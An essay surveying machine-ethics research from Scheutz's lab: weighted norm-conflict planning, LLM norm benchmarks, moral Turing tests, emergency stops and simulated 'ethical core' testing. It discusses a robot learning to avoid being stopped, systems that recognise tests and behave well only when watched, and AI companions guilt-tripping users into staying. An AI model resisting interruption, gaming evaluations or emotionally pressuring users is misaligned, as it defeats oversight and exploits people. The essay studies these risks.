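In standard deontic logic, if two obligations conflict so that nobody can fulfill both, then everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by letting a robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty for doing so. They write each norm as a weight and a temporal logic statement of what must hold over time. They tested the method on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person.

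| Norm | Statement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | *G roomsClean* | 1 |
| Don't interrupt someone who is talking | *∀h. G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)))* | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | *G ¬robotDamaged* | 200 |
| Don't let humans get injured | *∀x. G (human(x) → ¬injured(x))* | 40,000 |

The software converts each statement into an automaton, a small machine whose state records what the norm needs to remember about the past. At every time step, the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and costs the robot the norm's weight. The total cost of a course of action is

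*Viol = Σₜ γᵗ · Wₜ*

where *Wₜ* is the combined weight of the norms suspended at time *t*. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less. The planner looks for the behavior with the lowest expected cost.

In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up will damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Leaving it means a dirty room, with a penalty of 1, and a one-in-eight chance at each step that the person will walk in and get hurt, with a penalty of 40,000. Waiting even one step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums up the glass.

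In another, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. It needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking. The robot can then leave the glass where it is, which means giving up on a clean room forever. The expected cost is

*5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96*

This is less than the 200 for damaging itself, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor.

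That decision depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a room that stays dirty forever adds up to a penalty of only 100. With γ at 0.999 and the same norms and weights, the penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would do better to damage itself and clean up. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but the alternatives they consider have problems too. For example, a planner that minimized only the long-run average penalty would give no weight to temporary violations.

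The method is also slow. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and twenty would give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest having the robot guess which norms are relevant and ignore the rest, but a robot that guessed wrong would ignore a relevant norm without weighing it. The planner also needs to know in advance how likely every outcome of every action is.

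The 2017 planner couldn't justify its choices to a person. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave that for future work, though they expect explicit norms to make it easier. The calculation does include a good reason for interrupting the call, which is that the person might otherwise have stepped on the glass. But if the robot reported only that 103.96 is less than 200, it would be giving the kind of justification Scheutz rejected in 2014, when he said robots must do more than point to the highest utility.

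The robot also needs a weight for each norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presents an algorithm that infers the weights of given norms from observed behavior. This keeps the norms readable, but the shoplifting problem arises again, because an algorithm that observed thieves would assign a low weight to the norm against stealing.

In a dissertation at TU Wien, Neufeld argues that linear temporal logic, the kind used here, is limited as a tool for normative reasoning. The vacuum cleaner shows one such limit. It treats every norm as an obligation and has no separate way to represent a permission, such as the permission not to obey that led the robot on the desk to refuse to walk.

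### Whether language models already know the norms

Companies are exploring whether LLMs can direct robots, which would be much easier than surveying people about libraries. The lab has compared the two approaches using mugs. In Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz's *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, 54 people looked at pictures and clicked on the mug they thought someone would pick up. Between 81% and 98% gave the expected answer, depending on the scene. In one scene, two norms conflicted because a man was about to knock his coffee off the table with his elbow. Almost 89% said his companion would grab the mug, although people normally leave other people's mugs alone. The researchers then gave DIARC written norms that rule out unsuitable mugs, and the robot used them to work out which mug a person meant.

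In SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), the larger test, Abrams and colleagues gave LLMs written descriptions of 9,000 such scenes. They first wrote 120 scenes, each with an ambiguous request and five to seven objects, and asked 210 people which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fit the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. They then used templates to generate the full set from these 51, with 1,000 scenes for each of seven norms and two conflicts between norms, but no one checked the generated scenes individually.

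GPT-4.1 picked the right object 57% of the time from the description alone. Adding a formal description in logic raised this to only 60%, but also listing the norms raised it to 99.6%. With the same additions, the smallest Llama model's score fell from 34% to 27%.

The 57% is not as bad as it looks, because people often disagreed with the answer key too. Depending on the category, between 31% and 65% of their responses named only the expected object. The figure was lowest for a conflict in a library between removing dirty items from the floor and tidying up books. Across all 51 scenes it was 50%, while the eleven models tested on them scored between 39% and 69%. The comparison is rough, since people could tick several objects and often ticked the expected one along with others, but it gives little reason to think that the models understood these norms worse than people did.

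*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight newer models on a harder version of the problem. Each model was given transcripts of group chats in which everyone follows an unstated norm, and had to write a next message that fit. One group of friends, for example, might respond to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 47.4%. When the prompt mentioned that a norm might apply, without naming it, Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

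These numbers are rough too. There were only 38 scenarios, and the researchers discarded any in which an earlier Gemini model's default reply already fit the norm, which lowers scores under an ordinary prompt. A Gemini model also judged all the replies, including those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, gains of 34 and 47 percentage points are hard to dismiss. In SNIC, the models were given the norms, while here the two best models inferred an unwritten norm from a few examples once prompted to look for one. This weakens the case for writing down every local norm by hand. It weakens the case for explicit weights less, because each chat tested a single norm and the models never had to choose between two.

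## Testing, stopping and trusting moral machines

If a language model can pick up an unwritten norm from a few examples, perhaps a robot can behave well without explicit norms. Scheutz made his main argument for explicit norms in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), before language models could do this. He argued that robots working among people must meet human normative expectations or risk causing harm. He added that no existing cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence. That would mean the robot on the desk lacked it too, although it had refused an unsafe order two years earlier.

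### The case for explicit ethical agents

The term comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions can help or harm someone, such as a coffeemaker that makes the coffee too hot. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify what is ethically relevant in a situation and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict.

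Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, an earlier chapter, sets out the argument in more detail. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Robots increasingly make their own decisions, and people are already deploying them.
2. Designers can't foresee every situation, and they have even less control over robots that learn.
3. Any ordinary decision can turn into one where acting, or failing to act, harms someone.
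4. The algorithms that robots use to choose actions take no account of morality.
5. Banning autonomous robots is unrealistic.

Scheutz concludes that the only way to minimize the harm is to build robots that recognize morally charged situations and reason about them with explicit norms, principles and values.

Scheutz's examples of unforeseen harm are everyday accidents. A cat jumps onto a parked robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, scares the cat off and leaves it with a sprained ankle. A warehouse robot stops suddenly as a safety precaution because a worker has come too close, and the worker runs into it and is injured. Neither robot can detect that it has hurt anyone, so neither can learn from the accident.

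Scheutz then considers whether designers could fix such robots with a few extra rules. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation *S*, do action *A*", but *A* is wrong in *S*. The designer could add a list of impermissible actions, *ImpAct*, and have the robot check it first:

*in S ∧ ¬(A ∈ ImpAct) do A*

The robot now does nothing, which may also be wrong. The designer could add inaction to the list and tell the robot to choose the best action from those that remain:

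*PermAct = {A | applicable(A, S) ∧ ¬(A ∈ ImpAct)}*

If every option is impermissible, the robot has no permissible action to choose. It could then choose the action with the highest utility, but its measure of utility may have little to do with morality. For example, it might call for help instead of carrying a badly wounded person to a hospital, because carrying them would use too much energy.

Including moral costs in the utility calculation creates further problems. The robot may not know how much harm an action will do, and finding out may also cause harm. Scheutz imagines a military transport robot carrying wounded people that detours into enemy territory to find out whether it can rescue another soldier. The detour puts its passengers at risk before the robot has decided whether to attempt the rescue.

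Scheutz gives an example of a dilemma in which a robot looks after a largely immobile person who wakes up in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor first, but the connection is down. It knows the medication would be harmless. Scheutz thinks a human carer's decision would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy they felt, and whether they could later justify breaking the rule. He wants robots to reason in a similar way, but doesn't say what this one should do.

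The premises show that built-in precautions are not enough, but not that explicit reasoning would do better. The lab's simulated vacuum cleaner can at least choose between bad options, but only if every norm has a weight, and Scheutz argued in the chapter that appropriate numbers would often be unavailable in a real dilemma.

Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) defend a narrower conclusion. They think implicit ethical agents are clearly better where possible, because developers can evaluate the machine's moral choices while building it and give assurances about what it will do. They see explicit reasoning as the only option when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that. This seems right, and it means the case for explicit agents is much stronger with a care robot than with a fenced-off factory machine.

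### Disagreement, new situations and trained systems

An obvious objection is that philosophers don't agree on an ethical theory, so nobody knows which one to give a robot. Scheutz admits that it isn't clear what human moral competence consists of either. He replies that robots are arriving anyway and that researchers can't wait for moral psychologists and philosophers to reach a consensus. That is a good reason to start the research, but a deployed robot will still have to act on someone's answer to these questions without that consensus.

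Scheutz's emphasis on norms helps in a library, where a robot can learn to be quiet without choosing between Kant's and Mill's moral theories. It helps less in the pain medication case, where the robot has both norms and they conflict.

Explicit rules can also fail in situations nobody foresaw, such as the raised knife, so the second premise counts against them too. Scheutz could answer that general rules cover cases nobody has listed. A rule against actions that might harm a person applies to dropping a hot pan as well as a knife. But the robot still needs to know that a falling pan can burn someone. Explicit rules have a clearer advantage after a failure, when people can add the missing rule.

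Trained systems that behave well without hand-written rules are a more serious challenge today than they were in 2017. Scheutz told Tufts Now in 2024 that ChatGPT had summarized his work well but included a book he never wrote. He said that people can never be sure such a system's output is true, and that researchers don't know how it answers questions it wasn't trained on.

The invented book is weak evidence about current models, which are far better. His point about understanding still matters, because if nobody knows why a system behaved well in a thousand cases, those cases are only limited evidence of how it will behave in an unusual new one. The lab prefers a hybrid system that learns within explicit norms.

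Language models also blur Moor's distinction. A model given a list of norms can produce text that cites the relevant one and explains how it applies, which looks a lot like explicit ethical reasoning. But the reasons in that text may not be what caused the model's behavior, so an evaluator needs to know more than whether its output about ethics is sensible.

### Passing for a moral person

In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation to morality. The test is attractive because it avoids the dispute over ethical theories. The machine only has to be indistinguishable from a person, whether or not it would satisfy Kant or Mill.

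Thomas Arnold, a researcher in the lab, and Scheutz reject the idea in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) because they think imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating a machine, even if the judge considers its actions as well as its conversation. A machine could deceive the judge by answering as a decent person would, then behave differently at work. It could also give acceptable answers for bad reasons. People could easily miss this, as the later experiment with GPT-4's replies to improper commands suggests.

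Imitation also sets the wrong standard for a machine that could do better than people. If a robot noticed a danger that almost anyone would overlook, it would have to keep quiet about it to pass the test.

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. In computer science, this usually means proving that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers, whereas a test samples only some of them. Arnold and Scheutz use the word more broadly. They want designers to build transparent, accountable reasoning processes that reliably indicate how the system will perform. For the robot with the knife, an engineer could check that no chain of its rules lets it release a knife in front of a person.

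Verifying that a robot meets its specification would be more useful than any number of conversations with it, but the robot could follow its rules perfectly and still hurt someone its camera missed. Verification also can't establish that the specification is ethical, which brings back the disagreement that the moral Turing test was meant to avoid.

In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz focus on everyday interaction rather than rare dilemmas. A hospital robot may have to decide every day whether to interrupt a conversation or enter someone's room, but it will probably never have to choose which of five people dies. Everyday conduct is also easier to evaluate, because researchers can observe it many times.

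### Why an emergency stop may come too late

Even a carefully verified robot could go wrong, so it seems sensible to give people a way to stop it. But a robot that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University gave the example of a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, someone shuts the robot down and takes it inside. It loses its reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to prevent interruptions from influencing some learning algorithms in this way.

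Arnold and Scheutz argue in *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late* (2018) that work on emergency stop buttons focuses on the wrong moment, because by the time someone wants to press the button, the system has already gone wrong. A person also has to notice the problem and react quickly enough. In one of Scheutz's earlier examples, a child runs in front of a self-driving car, which must either hit the child or swerve into a parked car with someone inside. No passenger would have time to press a button. Even a timely stop doesn't reveal what was wrong with the system's decisions.

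Their alternative is an "ethical core" that keeps testing the system while it is in use. One part generates scenarios, and another simulates a world in which the system has to act on them. Scheutz later received a patent for a related method. As Tufts Now described it in 2024, the method clones the robot's operating system and runs the clone through simulated tests. If the clone meets the required norms, the robot may keep operating in the real world. Otherwise, the safety system can override the robot's intended actions or shut it down.

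Suppose a care robot has learned that patients stop complaining after a sedative. In the simulation, its clone meets a patient in pain and can't reach the supervisor. If the clone reaches for the sedative, the safety system can intervene before the robot gives it to a real patient. A stop button would help only if someone in the room recognized the mistake in time. Repeated testing is especially useful for a robot that keeps learning, because it might later fail a test it once passed.

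The method depends on the scenarios, though. If the generator never produces one in which a patient is in pain and the connection is broken, the clone may pass every test and the robot may still misuse the sedative. Someone also has to set the standard for passing, which here would mean deciding whether the robot may ever give medication without permission, the question Scheutz left open.

### When the system knows it is a test

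The main objection to this kind of testing is that it fails if the system can tell it is being tested. A system that behaves well only in simulations would pass and then misbehave in the real world. Arnold and Scheutz saw this problem and want to keep the ethical core hidden from the system by controlling what it remembers and designing scenarios that do not reveal the test.

Keeping a machine from recognizing a test is harder than it may have seemed in 2018. By late 2026, frontier AI models increasingly showed signs of recognizing when they were being evaluated. Wiping a clone's memory would stop it from learning about earlier tests, but it could still notice that the lighting was too even or that the patient's story sounded contrived. A simulation for a physical robot has to imitate cameras, sounds and moving people, so it contains many such clues.

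A model that notices a scenario is artificial might still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But its good behavior is then weaker evidence, because the evaluator can't tell whether it would continue outside the test. A system could also mistake the real world for a simulation and do something harmful because it believes nobody could get hurt.

The objection applies much less to a robot like the one with the knife, whose rules contain nothing about tests, and most to the opaque learning systems that most need testing. Arnold and Scheutz had criticized the moral Turing test for being vulnerable to deception, and a simulation that tests only outward conduct has the same weakness. The best protection is probably to combine the simulation with the verification they proposed in 2016, and check how the clone reached its decision as well as what it did. So far, researchers can only imperfectly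 check how a large neural network reaches its decisions.

This is also a good reason to keep a stop control. A button doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the failure, and it can work when the simulation is inaccurate or the testing software has a fault. The patented method still relies on shutdown when other measures are not enough. The button should be independent of the software it is meant to stop, and the robot needs a safe way to stop. The warehouse worker got hurt because a robot stopped, and a robot lifting a patient shouldn't go limp.

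### One-sided bonds

A stop control is of little use if the person who could press it trusts the robot too much. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, a one-page paper from his time at Indiana, Scheutz warned that people would become attached to robots that could not return the feeling. He developed the argument in a 2012 book chapter with the same title. Human emotions evolved among creatures that have similar emotions, so guilt and empathy usually limit how far one person will exploit another's affection. In his example, a hacker takes over a personal robot and uses its relationship with its owner to sell products, and the robot has no guilt or empathy to limit the exploitation.

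Earlier evidence suggested that people form such bonds easily. Owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners named them, and some soldiers became attached to bomb-disposal robots, though neither machine was designed to inspire affection. The lab's protest experiments also showed that some people will give way to a robot that acts upset. None of this supports Scheutz's most extreme claim, that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies".

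Some philosophers doubt that a bond is bad just because it is one-sided. People love characters in novels, and someone who knows that a robot feels nothing isn't necessarily deceiving themselves. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about reciprocity, but not to the one about exploitation, because the hacker's trick works just as well on an owner who fully understands what the robot is.

Scheutz's proposed remedy is also doubtful. He suggested giving complex robots affective mechanisms that could become the basis for feelings about themselves and others. A hacker who controlled the robot could presumably switch these mechanisms off, and a robot that seemed to care might attract even stronger attachment. The lab later took a more balanced view. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) lists companionship, well-being and easier interaction among the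 possible benefits of attachment, and deception and subconscious influence among the more serious risks. It recommends rethinking relationships with social robots to keep as many of the benefits as possible.

Arnold and Scheutz also surveyed attitudes to sex robots in *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* (2016). According to Discover's *What Women and Men Want from Sex Robots*, they recruited 57 men and 43 women online and asked them to rate how appropriate various uses of such robots were on a seven-point scale. Vice's *How Women Really Feel About Sex Robots* reported that about two-thirds of the men said they would have sex with a robot, while about two-thirds of the women said they would not. Both groups thought that sex with a robot was more like masturbation than like sex with a person.

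An expanded survey in *Intimacy, Bonding, and Sex Robots* (2017) found similar differences between men and women. In it, Scheutz and Arnold argue that researchers should pay attention to intimacy in general, not only sex. The surveys measured attitudes toward machines that few participants had encountered, so they can't show whether users would become attached. Even people who classify a robot as a device may grow fond of it, as the Roomba owners did. Touch could make such fondness more likely. Arnold and Scheutz surveyed people about robot-initiated touch in *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, and they have urged designers of soft robots to avoid emotional manipulation and to model users' bonds with the robots on attachment to a tool, not a person.

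In 2024, the CNRS Ethics Committee, which advises France's national research organization, was still calling for large, long-term studies of how people bond with social robots in realistic settings. More evidence is available on chatbots. In a 2025 experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

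In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found more direct evidence of exploitation. When users of popular AI companion apps said goodbye, the companions often tried to make them feel guilty or put other emotional pressure on them, and experiments showed that such replies could keep people talking. This pressure came from the product itself, rather than from a hacker exploiting the owner's affection, as Scheutz had imagined.
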